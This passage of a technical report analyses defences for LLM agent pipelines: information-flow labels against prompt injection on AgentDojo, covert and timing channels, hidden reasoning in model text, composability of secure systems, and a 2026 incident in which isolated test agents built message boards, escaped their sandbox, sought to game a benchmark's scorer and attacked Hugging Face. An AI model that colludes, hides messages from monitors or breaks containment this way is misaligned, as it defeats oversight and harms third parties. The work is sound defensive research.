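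The proof does not cover the code that sends requests over the network, and developers must still label data sources correctly and put checks in the right tools. The theorem also treats tools and their data as part of the program, though Garby and colleagues acknowledge that a better model would allow for outside systems that act on their own.

### Results on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark tests whether agents can do useful work while resisting prompt injection. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack chat. In the attacked runs, it hides instructions in the data that the agent reads, then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal.

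In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, an ordinary agent with no defence allowed 152 successful attacks. FIDES with its policy checks turned off allowed 21, because nothing stopped the planner from opening untrusted variables. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent. This result depended on the labels, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from.

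The checks made the ordinary agent much less useful, and FIDES recovered part of the loss. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

On average, FIDES finished about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent when both had checks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the lead grew to 16 points, mainly because o1 made fewer mistakes with variables. Better models should therefore reduce the loss in completed tasks, but they won't eliminate it, because some tasks conflict with the policy itself. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trusted-action rule forbids.

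Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in LLMbda, called Randori, on the banking tasks only. Randori first practises its plan on mock data, so that error messages from failed attempts contain nothing untrusted, and then writes a final version for the real account. The test paired 16 user tasks with nine attacks each and ran every pair three times with each of three models, for 1,296 attacked runs in total. All but two of the attacks failed. Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL with its policy checks off and on. These are the results for the two models that they used with both systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5:

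| System | Tasks solved, GPT-5.2 | Tasks solved, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, GPT-5.2 | Successful attacks, MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 2 of 432 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | Not reported | 26 of 48 | Not reported | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 1 of 240 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 | 0 of 357 |

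With its checks turned on, CaMeL failed almost half of the tasks it had solved without them. Two other groups also found low scores for CaMeL when they compared it with their own defences. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 30% of AgentDojo's tasks with GPT-4o-mini, against 64% for an undefended agent, while the attack success rate fell from 31% to zero. In the tests in *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL solved 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack, and it stopped all 629 attacks. Both groups had an interest in CaMeL scoring poorly, and both had to adapt its code to a new test setup, but their results agree closely.

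The comparison between Randori and CaMeL is less certain. With only 16 distinct tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more, so there could be a real difference despite the finding that Randori "matches CaMeL without checks". Randori's policies are also somewhat less strict than CaMeL's, and its planner can make exceptions to them.

High scores for resisting attacks are limited evidence that the labels work, because in 97 of the 144 pairs the attack needed a tool that no sensible plan for the user's task would include. Writing the plan in advance was usually enough to defeat those attacks, so the other 47 pairs are the real test of the labels. CaMeL without checks still failed twice in the easier group. When told to follow the instructions in a file, its planner wrote a program that would carry out any instructions the file contained, which gave control back to the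 attacker.

### An invoice with a false amount

Suppose the company ordered £36,000 of printing from Calder Print, but Calder's invoice is for £40,000 and contains no hidden instructions. The agent follows a plan written in advance, takes the account number from the supplier register, and uses a quarantined model to extract the amount from the invoice. The model correctly returns £40,000.

The invoice cannot add a step to the plan, change the payee or make the agent send an email. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes the same limit in a plan that emails someone's schedule to their boss: a hostile calendar entry can corrupt the message but cannot change who receives it. In the invoice case, the outsider controls the amount, and the company would overpay by £4,000.

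The amount is correctly marked U, but whether the payment goes through depends on the tool's policy. Randori's tool for sending money requires a trusted recipient and checks that the recipient may read the amount. It doesn't require the amount to be trusted, so it would make this payment. Its tool for scheduling a payment does require a trusted amount, so it would refuse. It would also refuse every honest invoice, because the mark records that an outsider supplied the amount but not whether the amount is right.

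The company could take the amount from its trusted order database and use the invoice only to decide whether to pay. The agent would compare the two amounts, pay £36,000 if they matched, and otherwise ask the clerk. The result of the comparison is still untrusted because it depends on the invoice, so a strict policy would not let it trigger a payment. The company would need to make an exception for that result.

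### The dispute over endorsement

Such an exception is called an endorsement, in which a program deliberately treats untrusted data as trusted. Declassification is the equivalent exception for secrets. Much office work requires acting on what outsiders say, which an agent can't do without endorsement. But at each endorsement, the guarantee against untrusted influence no longer applies.

Costa and colleagues would allow exceptions based on how much information an answer can carry. A yes or no gives an attacker one bit of influence, and a choice among n categories gives at most log₂ n bits. A yes or no would be enough to compare the two amounts. But one bit can still matter if it decides whether the company pays £36,000. The limit also applies to each answer separately, so an attacker's influence can add up over many answers. It is also unclear how much text is safe to allow. One proposal that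 Willison discusses would let a coding agent see method names of up to 30 characters from an untrusted source, and he suspects that even this could be enough for an attack. FIDES's own tests did not use restricted answers, so its results don't show how well they work.

Garby and colleagues object that such exceptions are hard to audit, because an inspector of a run can't tell a harmless exception from a real leak. LLMbda requires the program to make each endorsement explicit. Another theorem shows that secrets remain as well protected as before, whatever the program endorses and whatever untrusted text an attacker supplies. An endorsement can let a false amount through, but it can't remove the mark S from a ledger price.

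The theorem offers no such protection against untrusted influence. In the benchmark, both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, which told the agent to pay a bill described in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, and the plan endorsed those contents. With endorsement turned off, LLMbda blocks the attack but also the legitimate version of the task. CaMeL's developers encountered the same case and excluded it from the attacks they aim to stop.

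Garby and colleagues consider two ways to restrict endorsement. One prevents a program from endorsing data that already depends on an earlier endorsement, so an attacker can't use one exception to obtain another. This would barely restrict Randori, because its plans don't chain endorsements. The other, which Costa and colleagues also suggest, permits endorsing only values from a short fixed list. This would reject the account numbers and amounts that the banking tasks need. For those, Garby and colleagues rely on the user's decision, since someone who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file has chosen to trust that file. This is reasonable if the user wrote the file, but less so if a supplier emailed it.

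In Randori, the planning model decides what to endorse before it sees any untrusted data. This protects the decision from injected text but not from the model's own aims. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops an over-permissive planner from endorsing anything. If a plan contains no endorsements, they say, even a fully compromised model must comply with the tools' policies. However, those policies check where data came from, and the system treats a model's output as trusted if the model has read nothing untrusted. If a misaligned planner put an invented account number in the plan, the number would not be marked as untrusted, and a policy that required a trusted recipient would accept it.

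## Covert channels: passing information by unintended means

Labels follow data that a program copies or combines, but not information that one component conveys to another by, for example, taking longer to answer. If the reader and the payer ran the same misaligned model, the payer could try to send secrets to the reader this way, and the scaffold would have no data to label.

### The confinement problem

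In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to a service that someone else wrote. The service needs the data to do its work, so the customer can't withhold it. The customer wants to be sure that the service cannot pass the data to the service's owner, whatever its code does. A company that puts a secret into a model's context is in the same position. The company may not find out about a leak, because a leak usually leaves no sign, whereas poor work shows up as wrong results.

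Lampson listed several ways a service could leak data. It could write the data to a file that the service's owner can read, send the owner a message, or hide information in its bill, which the owner has to see. It could also vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that another of the owner's programs runs faster or slower. He called this last kind a covert channel, because the load on the machine isn't intended to carry information.

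Later authors use the term more broadly and divide covert channels into two types. In a storage channel, one program changes something that another program can read, such as the toy machine's shared file counter. In a timing channel, one program changes how long an operation takes for another program.

Lampson's simplest rule for confinement forbids the service from calling any other program. He considered this impractical, since even an innocent-looking request to the operating system can leak information. A second rule allows calls only to programs that the customer trusts or that run under the same confinement.

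### Covert channels and similar leaks

Several kinds of leak resemble covert channels but need different defences. They differ in whether the sender intends to leak and whether the designer meant the medium for communication:

| Kind of leak | Does the sender intend it? | Is the medium meant for communication? | Example in the invoice pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert channel | Yes | No | A misaligned payer varies its load on the processor, and the reader times its own work |
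| Side channel | No | No | A hijacked reader times its own work while an honest payer handles a secret |
| Permitted channel put to another use | Sometimes | Yes | The payer puts a rival's price in a payment reference |
| Hidden content in ordinary text | Sometimes | Yes | A normal-looking receipt carries a second message in its wording |

A cooperating sender can leak information much faster than a victim that leaks by accident. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats covert channels as the worst case for the rate of a leak. It also points out that the two cases are not sharply distinct. In the Spectre attacks on processors, for example, the attacker makes harmless code act as the sender. Prompt injection can similarly turn an honest component of an agent system into a cooperating sender.

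Covert channels can also undermine integrity. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the US National Computer Security Center, gives an example similar to the invoice pipeline. Malicious code hidden in an accounts-payable program receives instructions over a covert channel from someone with no authority over payments, and the program then prints cheques it shouldn't. Similarly, a covert channel from the reader to the payer would bypass the planner. This would work only if the payer looked for the signal. An honest payer wouldn't, but the payer might if the same misaligned model ran both agents.

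### Measuring capacity

The capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry without errors in a given time:

```
bits per second = bits per use × uses per second
```

Even a slow covert channel can leak a useful amount of data over time. A channel that carries 10 bits a second leaks 864,000 bits (108 kilobytes) in a day, enough for the compressed text of a short book. A system that leaks one bit each time it runs leaks 1,250 bytes over 10,000 runs, enough for 39 encryption keys of 256 bits each.

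Noise lowers the number of bits per use but rarely closes a channel. If each use sends a 0 or a 1, and noise flips a fraction `e` of them at random, information theory gives:

```
bits per use = 1 − H(e)
H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)
```

With 11% of the bits flipped, the channel still carries half a bit per use. With 45% flipped, the output looks almost random, but the channel carries about 0.007 bits per use, or 7 bits a second at a thousand uses a second. The capacity reaches zero only when 50% are flipped. Lampson made the same point without the formula, saying that a service can get data through reliably however small its effect on the system, as long as the effect isn't zero.

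The number of uses per second depends on the machine. For two programs that take turns on one processor, Gligor gives a simple estimate:

```
uses per second = 1 / (time to set + time to read + 2 × time to switch programs)
```

On an IBM PS/2, one storage channel took about 3 milliseconds to set and 12 to read, and each switch took 3 milliseconds. This comes to about 47 bits a second. The same flaw would leak faster on a faster machine, so a measurement made years ago may no longer hold.

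### Capping capacity instead of seeking zero

Lampson suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might limit the capacity of covert channels, which would take fewer resources than closing them. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner similarly concluded in 1975 that systems could close storage channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels such as timing would slow the systems down unreasonably.

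The US Defense Department made this a policy in its 1985 criteria for secure computers, the Orange Book. The chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes rates above 100 bits a second as high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It accepts channels below 1 bit a second in most settings. It also recommends that, where possible, systems be able to record the use of any channel that can exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

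Gligor objects that these limits aren't based on any particular policy, and gives two cases to show that one limit can't suit every secret. In the first, a system that processes up to 10,000 satellite images of crops has a channel that leaks 10,000 bits a second. An attacker would need more than three minutes for each image and would get less than 0.2% of them in an hour, so Gligor considers the threat negligible. In the second, the system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay valid for eight hours. At 0.1 bits a second, a key would leak in under 11 minutes. Protecting the key for all eight hours would require a limit of about 0.002 bits a second.

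Most agents are closer to this second case, because the secrets that matter most to an attacker (passwords, tokens and keys) are short. Replacing a credential every few minutes may therefore help more than slowing a channel tenfold.

Designers can lower a channel's capacity by adding noise or delays. For example, many operating systems number new processes in order, which creates a channel like the one in the toy machine, with a capacity of 10 to 500 bits a second. Numbering processes randomly reduces that capacity to almost nothing and hardly affects performance. Making clocks slightly inaccurate also adds noise, but it slowed one VAX system by 5 to 6%.

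Recording the use of a channel is less reliable. A program can disguise its signals as normal activity and encrypt what it sends, so someone reading the log can't tell what leaked. Gligor considers recording impractical for some timing channels.

A cap on each channel also doesn't cap the total, because channels that run in parallel add up. If 500 copies of an agent each leak 0.1 bits a second, together they leak 50 bits a second. The Orange Book doesn't require anyone to add up channels this way, but a company that runs agents in large teams would have to.

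### Why seL4's proofs are silent on timing

The mathematical model behind seL4's confidentiality theorem contains memory and kernel objects but no clock. If the payer's secret makes the reader's next step take 200 nanoseconds instead of 40, nothing in the model changes. Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019) therefore write in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* that the verification cannot cover timing channels.

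In the notation of the separation section, a theorem that covered timing would need a stronger condition:

```
without a clock:  if s ~ t, then step(s) ~ step(t)
with a clock:     if s ~ t, then step(s) ~ step(t) and time(s) = time(t)
```

Here `time(s)` is how long the step takes from state `s`. The second condition holds only if any two states that count as looking the same also match in every part of the hardware that affects the observer's speed.

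Caches are the best-known example. A cache is a small, fast memory where the processor keeps recently used data. If the reader and the payer share one, the payer's work pushes out some of the reader's data, and the reader can detect this because its next accesses are slower. The kernel can't close this channel by checking permissions, because each program accesses only its own memory.

### Time protection

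Ge and colleagues added a set of defences to an experimental version of seL4, which they call time protection. When the processor switches from the payer to the reader, the kernel does roughly the following:

1. It clears the small caches and other records of recent activity that belong to that processor core.
2. It waits until a fixed time has passed. Clearing takes longer if the payer changed more data, so the delay itself would otherwise carry information.
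3. It continues in a separate copy of the kernel that belongs to the reader's partition, with only the reader's interrupts enabled.

Clearing the larger caches would take too long, and wouldn't help when several cores use them at once. The kernel divides these caches instead. Each page of memory can occupy only certain parts of a cache, so the kernel gives the partitions pages that never compete for the same part. The number of parts is limited:

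```
parts = cache size / (ways × page size)
```

A cache's "ways" are the slots where it can store a given piece of data. The Arm board that Ge and colleagues tested has a 1-megabyte cache with 16 ways, so the cache can be divided into 16 parts with the usual 4-kilobyte pages.

The separate kernel copies were necessary. When Ge and colleagues divided the cache between two programs but let them share a kernel, the programs could still communicate through the traces that kernel calls left in the cache. This channel carried 0.79 bits every 2 milliseconds, or 395 bits a second. With separate kernels, the measured figure fell to 0.0006 bits in the same interval, which Ge and colleagues call closed or negligible. If all of that were real leakage, it would amount to 0.3 bits a second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in about 14 minutes. That rate is acceptable under the Orange Book, though it might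 be too high for a bank.

With half the cache, most test programs on the Arm board ran less than 1% slower, and the worst affected ran 6.5% slower. On an Intel processor, most slowed by less than 2%.

However, one channel on the Intel processor stayed open, at about 0.05 bits per use. Ge and colleagues suspected the prefetcher, a circuit that predicts what data a program will need next, because switching it off reduced the channel to about an eighth of its size. Software can't clear some of the state in such circuits. According to Trustworthy Systems' project page *Time Protection*, complete time protection isn't possible on present hardware. The group's partners at ETH Zurich have built a RISC-V processor with an instruction that resets all such state on a core, and a RISC-V task group is considering the instruction for the standard.

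### Proving time protection

Even with suitable hardware, a proof faces the difficulty that nobody outside the manufacturer knows exactly how a processor orders its memory accesses. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, avoid the need to know. For each partition, they work out a set of addresses that it might touch, which can be larger than the set it really touches. The main requirement is then:

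```
addresses that partition p might touch ⊆ addresses that belong to p
```

If this holds, the order of the accesses doesn't matter, because the proof covers every order within the set. Buckley and colleagues proved that a kernel that meets this condition and a few others enforces time protection, as long as the hardware can clear or divide all the state that affects timing.

In the September 2026 talk *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) reports that the team is still working on the proof that seL4 meets the conditions. The original plan disrupted hundreds of existing seL4 proofs, so the team has switched to a method that disrupts fewer.

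The result also assumes a single processor core and partitions that never communicate, so it doesn't cover a pipeline. Communication is hard to protect because a one-way connection can leak backwards. With the one-way shared page described earlier, the reader isn't supposed to find out whether the planner has read its record. But reading the page changes the cache. As Sison explains, the sender (here the reader) can time its own next access to the page and detect that the receiver (the planner) has read it. This leak exists on a real processor but doesn't appear in the model without a clock.

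The kernel can close this channel by copying each record between two separate pages when it switches partitions. This adds about 19 to 34% to the time needed to transfer a page. The delay would hardly matter for short invoice records, since a single model call takes far longer than the transfer.

### A processor with proved timing isolation

Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues at MIT started from the hardware instead. In *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves* (2024), they designed a multicore processor and proved that programs on it behave as if each had its own machine, with the machines connected only by a declared interface. This extends Rushby's picture of separate computers to include the timing of every clock cycle. To their knowledge, it is the first machine-checked proof of this kind for a system with enclaves, which are protected areas for running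 programs.

The processor gives each core fixed turns to access memory, whether or not the other cores need theirs. When a program leaves a core, the hardware clears everything that the specification doesn't explicitly preserve. The specification describes this as replacing the old machine with a new one. Because it lists what may remain instead of what must be cleared, it also rules out leaks that nobody has discovered yet. Lau and colleagues didn't have to prove that the processor computes correct results, so design changes that don't affect isolation require few changes to the proof.

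The processor is a prototype, and they say it doesn't represent all the complications of commercial ones. The theorem guarantees that an attacker on the same machine learns no more than an attacker on a different machine could. It doesn't cover physical signals such as heat or power use, or stop a program from leaking its own secrets, for example through how long it runs. A payer that answered slowly when an account held little money would still reveal the low balance to anyone it answered.

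That limit matters a lot for agents because most can reach other machines. Ge and colleagues consider covert channels impossible to prevent between cloud customers whose virtual machines can communicate with the outside world. A hijacked agent that can send email can leak information that way instead of through the cache. Timing protection is still useful against side channels, where the victim isn't trying to leak. Against a misaligned agent, it is worth adding only after the designer has restricted the agent's ordinary connections.

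### One bit per run

A theorem may deliberately leave out channels other than timing. LLMbda's theorem also allows a secret to affect whether a run finishes, which seems harmless because an observer learns at most one bit from it.

Garby and colleagues show how that one-bit leak can grow in CaMeL. An ordinary Python loop surrounds CaMeL's interpreter and tries again when a plan fails. If a policy check blocks a plan because of a secret, the loop receives one bit about the secret, and the labels don't track that bit outside the interpreter. The loop can then start another run, which may reveal another bit, and repeated runs can leak the whole secret.

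Each bit an attacker learns can halve the number of remaining possibilities, so `k` runs that leak one bit each can distinguish up to 2ᵏ secrets. Twenty bits can single out one of about a million prices.

A designer can put the retry loop inside the tracked program, where LLMbda's labels cover it. But something outside must start that program, such as a timer or a scaffold that restarts crashed agents, and the same problem can occur there. The company therefore needs to limit the number of restarts, based on the length of the secret. For example, the scaffold could allow three attempts and then ask the clerk. This would limit the leak to about three bits per task, although an agent that handles thousands of tasks with the same secret could still leak it over time.

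### Filters on outgoing traffic

Many sandboxes allow egress (outgoing network traffic) only to approved destinations. In October 2026, the security company AIR reported that agents in one widely used sandbox could get data past such a filter through an approved server (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*).

Lampson's second rule lets a confined program call another program only if that program is trusted or also confined. A list of approved destinations isn't enough for confinement, because the filter can check where a connection goes but not what happens to the data afterwards. An approved server on the internet is seldom confined, so approving it means trusting it not to pass on anything it receives.

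A company can apply the rule by approving only servers that it would trust with every secret the agent holds. If that leaves too few servers for the agent to do its job, the company can take secrets away from the agent until it can approve enough servers. Even a well-run server usually keeps logs, and anyone who can read them learns something from each request.

### Hidden signals in model-written text

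Models communicate mostly in text, and text can carry hidden information besides its plain meaning. In 2023, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt trained language models to hide steps of their reasoning in text that human readers couldn't decode. As a defence, they tested having a second model paraphrase the text. Under the right conditions, this limited even their best encoding schemes to 3 bits of hidden information per kilobyte of text.

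Even at 3 bits per one-kilobyte message, an agent that writes 200 such messages a day could leak 600 bits, enough for two 256-bit keys. The 3-bit figure applies only to the schemes that Roger and Greenblatt built, and a more capable model might find better ones. A misaligned paraphrasing model could also preserve the signal on purpose.

Training one model on another's output can also transfer traits unintentionally. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists acquired the trait, though the numbers had no visible connection with owls. Misaligned behaviour also passed between models this way, even after the researchers filtered the data. The effect generally did not appear when the two models had different base models.

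These experiments show that a person or a filter can read a text without noticing everything it carries. They don't show that deployed agents send each other secret messages. Roger and Greenblatt trained their models to hide information, and the effect that Cloud and colleagues found occurs in training, not when one agent reads another's message. No kernel theorem covers influence through training data, though. If the company trained next year's payer on this year's planner messages, the planner could influence the payer that way.

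### What follows for connections between agents

A designer should therefore assume that a component that sends free text can send anything it knows. Reading the messages or scanning them for secrets may catch careless leaks, but it can't guarantee that nothing leaks. If the planner mustn't learn the prices in the ledger, the payer must either not know them or not write free text to the planner.

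The obvious reply is to make messages narrower. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of a bill could reduce what a service hides in it to "a few bits or tens of bits". The same calculation works for agents. Suppose the payer sends the planner a receipt after each payment of up to £40,000:

| Form of the receipt | Most bits the payer can choose |
|---|---|
| 1,000 characters of free text, from a set of 64 characters | 6,000 |
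| One of four status codes, and an amount in pence | About 24 |
| One of four status codes; the payment monitor fills in the amount | 2 |
| The payment monitor writes the whole receipt | 0 |

The first step, from free text to fixed fields, reduces the capacity by a factor of 250. The later steps follow another of Lampson's rules, masking, under which the caller rather than the confined program determines what goes into the channel. He compared it to a purchase order, where the customer knows the price before the bill arrives. Here the payment monitor acts as the caller, because it has the amount and contains no model.

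Narrow messages give up the flexibility of free text, which is a large part of the reason for using a language model. A status code can't convey that half a delivery arrived damaged and that the supplier has offered a credit. The payer could choose a code meaning "needs attention" and leave the clerk a written explanation that the planner never sees. This keeps the connection between the agents narrow, but it takes up the clerk's time.

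Two bits per receipt can still be too many, since 200 payments a day add up to 400 bits, more than enough for one key. The table also covers only the contents of the receipts. The payer chooses the timing and order of payments, which the planner can observe even if the monitor writes every receipt. The monitor could hold all receipts until the evening and release them in alphabetical order by supplier. This delay would hardly matter for invoices due in 30 days, but it would be impractical for an agent that has to answer a customer within seconds.

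## Pipelines of several agents and the services they share

Most of the guarantees described so far concern one kernel, one scaffold or one payment right. A system that connects several such parts can be insecure even when each part has been correctly proved secure.

On a single machine, seL4's confidentiality theorem avoids the problem because it covers all the partitions and their connections together. The problem returns when a designer connects several machines, or several programs that each have their own proof.

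### Two secure systems that leak when connected

*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that two systems can each meet a noninterference-style definition of security and still leak secrets when connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which McCullough co-wrote, gives a worked example. The example uses deducibility security, a looser definition than the 1982 equation, which only makes sense for machines whose inputs fully determine their outputs. Deducibility security requires that an observer can never use what they see to rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs.

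In the example, two machines, A and B, each receive secret inputs and can send secret messages at any time. After a public `stop` signal, each machine publicly reports whether it has handled an odd or even number of secret inputs and messages. Neither report alone reveals anything about that machine's inputs, because the machine might have sent one more secret message, which would have switched the count between odd and even.

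Now connect the machines, so that A's messages go to B and B's go to A. Both then count the same messages:

```
A's report = (secret inputs to A + messages between A and B) mod 2
B's report = (secret inputs to B + messages between A and B) mod 2
```

Suppose A received one secret input from outside, B received none, and they exchanged four messages. A reports odd and B reports even. With five messages the reports swap, but they still differ. They differ exactly when the total number of secret inputs is odd, so anyone who compares them learns whether that total is odd or even. The messages are enough to hide each machine's inputs when its report is read alone, but both reports depend on the same messages, so comparing the reports cancels the messages' effect.

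McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, describes a stronger definition, restrictiveness, that survives connection. A restrictive machine accepts any input at any time and follows two more rules. Here `s ~ t` again means that two states look the same to the observer, and `i ≈ j` means that two sequences of events do:

```
if s ~ t, i ≈ j, and s can move to s' on inputs i,
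then t can move to some t' on inputs j, with s' ~ t'

if s ~ t, and s can move to s' while producing outputs o,
then t can move to some t' while producing outputs p,
with p ≈ o and s' ~ t'
```

Under the first rule, a secret input must not change anything that affects what the observer sees later. B breaks this rule because a secret input just before `stop` changes B's report and leaves B no time to send another message.

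We can prove that restrictive machines can be safely connected by following a message from A to B. If A sends a message from one of two states that look the same, the second rule guarantees a matching message from the other state. B receives these matching messages as inputs, so the first rule keeps B's states looking the same too.

Brackin and colleagues point out that an untrusted program is automatically restrictive if it works at a single level of secrecy, receives nothing from higher levels and sends nothing to lower ones. Only programs that handle data at several levels, such as a file server, need to be proved restrictive. A designer who isolates every agent perfectly therefore still has to verify the services the agents share.

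Zakinthinos and Lee proved McCullough's conjecture that connecting systems without feedback preserves noninterference. In the example, if B's messages went somewhere other than A, A wouldn't count them, and they would again hide the result of the comparison. The chain from the reader to the planner to the payer has no feedback. Receipts from the payer to the planner would add feedback, and so does a model provider that all three agents use. Zakinthinos and Lee also give a method for connecting systems with feedback, but the designer has to apply it deliberately.

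Many practical tools enforce a weaker condition that ignores whether a program gets stuck. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that two programs that each meet this condition can violate it when they run in parallel. For example, suppose one agent stalls if a secret price is above £10,000 and otherwise posts "low", while another stalls if the price is £10,000 or less and otherwise posts "high". Each agent alone meets the condition because it either posts its one fixed word or stays silent. When both run, the posted word reveals whether the price is above £10,000. LLMbda's theorem also ignores whether a run finishes, so two LLMbda programs running in parallel would probably need a further proof.

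### A budget that two agents overspend together

Rules about totals can fail in a similar way even when no secrets are involved. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes two agents that share a budget of $100,000. Agent A can spend $45,000 and agent B $60,000. Either purchase alone fits the budget, but each agent sees only its own part of the records, so both may spend at once and exceed the budget by $5,000. Database researchers call this write skew.

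Sterling's remedy is a single program that sees all the spending and is the only one that can approve it. For this budget, it would do the following:

```
spent = 0
for each request, one at a time:
    if spent + amount ≤ 100,000: add amount to spent, and approve
    otherwise: refuse
```

Sterling calls this program a meta-agent, but it makes decisions using a fixed list of checks, not a language model. The total therefore stays within the limit whatever the agents propose, even after a prompt injection. Sterling contrasts this with the common practice of asking a model whether a change is acceptable and following its answer. The proof assumes that someone wrote the right rule, and a person with authority can still override the rule.

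Another solution is to divide the budget in advance, so that the agents' separate limits add up to no more than $100,000. This needs no shared program, but one agent can't use money that another leaves unspent. If each agent's limit were $50,000, B could never make its purchase, even if A spent nothing.

The invoice company faces the same choice. The payment monitor enforces the ceiling on each payment right, but a clerk could create ten rights of £40,000 each when the bank account holds only £300,000. Either the monitor must also check the total paid, or the ceilings must add up to no more than the balance.

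A shared decision-maker can also leak information between agents. If it refuses B's request for $60,000, B learns that A has spent more than $40,000. This is harmless if A's spending is no secret, but any service that two agents share can reveal something about one to the other, and a complicated service can reveal far more.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing reached the internet through a shared service and then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

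According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled network access separately. Many runs needed to install software packages. To keep these runs from contacting public package sites, OpenAI ran an internal registry, Artifactory, that could fetch packages from outside and pass them on. Many of the runs logged in to the registry with the same credential.

On 12 May, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach for its task, so it left a note in the registry asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. The shared credential let them store files and read what others had stored, so they could use the registry as a message board without exploiting any flaw.

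The agents also found flaws in the registry's code. One had given them internet access by 26 May, and another, previously unknown, gave them administrator privileges on the registry on 26 June.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice the problem. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders correctly traced it to a test whose agents were using the registry to exchange messages and get onto the network. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic made the registry unavailable, and investigators found signs that someone had taken it over.

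OpenAI then rebuilt the registry, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the kinds of requests agents could send. But the people leading the response hadn't yet understood why the messages mattered, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet through the registry again and set up a new message board, this time in folder names instead of file contents. OpenAI had trained the main model involved while the earlier board was in use, and found that training had rewarded this kind of improvised communication.

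Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying the records. They found that about 1,200 agents, all meant to be isolated from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Most of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had an impossible task. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, according to OpenAI. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among these 198. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring program.

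The agents got into Hugging Face's systems by using login credentials that its users had accidentally published and by exploiting flaws they found. They ran code on 41 of its production workers, the processes that handle datasets, and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, a week after it ended. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

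### What a verified hypervisor would have changed

Suppose OpenAI had run all of this on a hypervisor with a complete proof of isolation, which goes beyond what Amazon has proved so far. The table shows how each step would have been affected:

| What the agents did | What failed, if anything | Effect of a verified hypervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanged messages | Nothing; they used a permitted connection to the registry | None |
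| Reached the internet | The registry's code, over the same permitted connection | None |
| Took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox (9 July) | The sandbox inside the virtual machine | None on this step, but it would confine them to that virtual machine |
| Took control of a machine that ran the registry (19 July) | A Linux kernel that containers shared | Could have contained the damage if each container had its own virtual machine |
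| Entered Hugging Face | Leaked credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems | None |

OpenAI describes no case in which an agent broke through a hypervisor, so the proof would have ruled out a kind of attack that the agents didn't use. Separate virtual machines could have helped on 19 July, in line with the advice in iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* against running untrusted programs on a shared kernel. But most of that benefit would have come from using virtual machines, not from verifying the hypervisor. OpenAI also says that the activity on 19 July played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

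On 9 July, an agent that already controlled its virtual machine tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's separate network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then went through the registry, which had the internet access the agent lacked, making the registry a confused deputy. The design declared connections from the agents to the registry and from the registry to the internet. A noninterference theorem for that design would have allowed agents to affect the internet through the registry, so it would have remained true throughout the incident.

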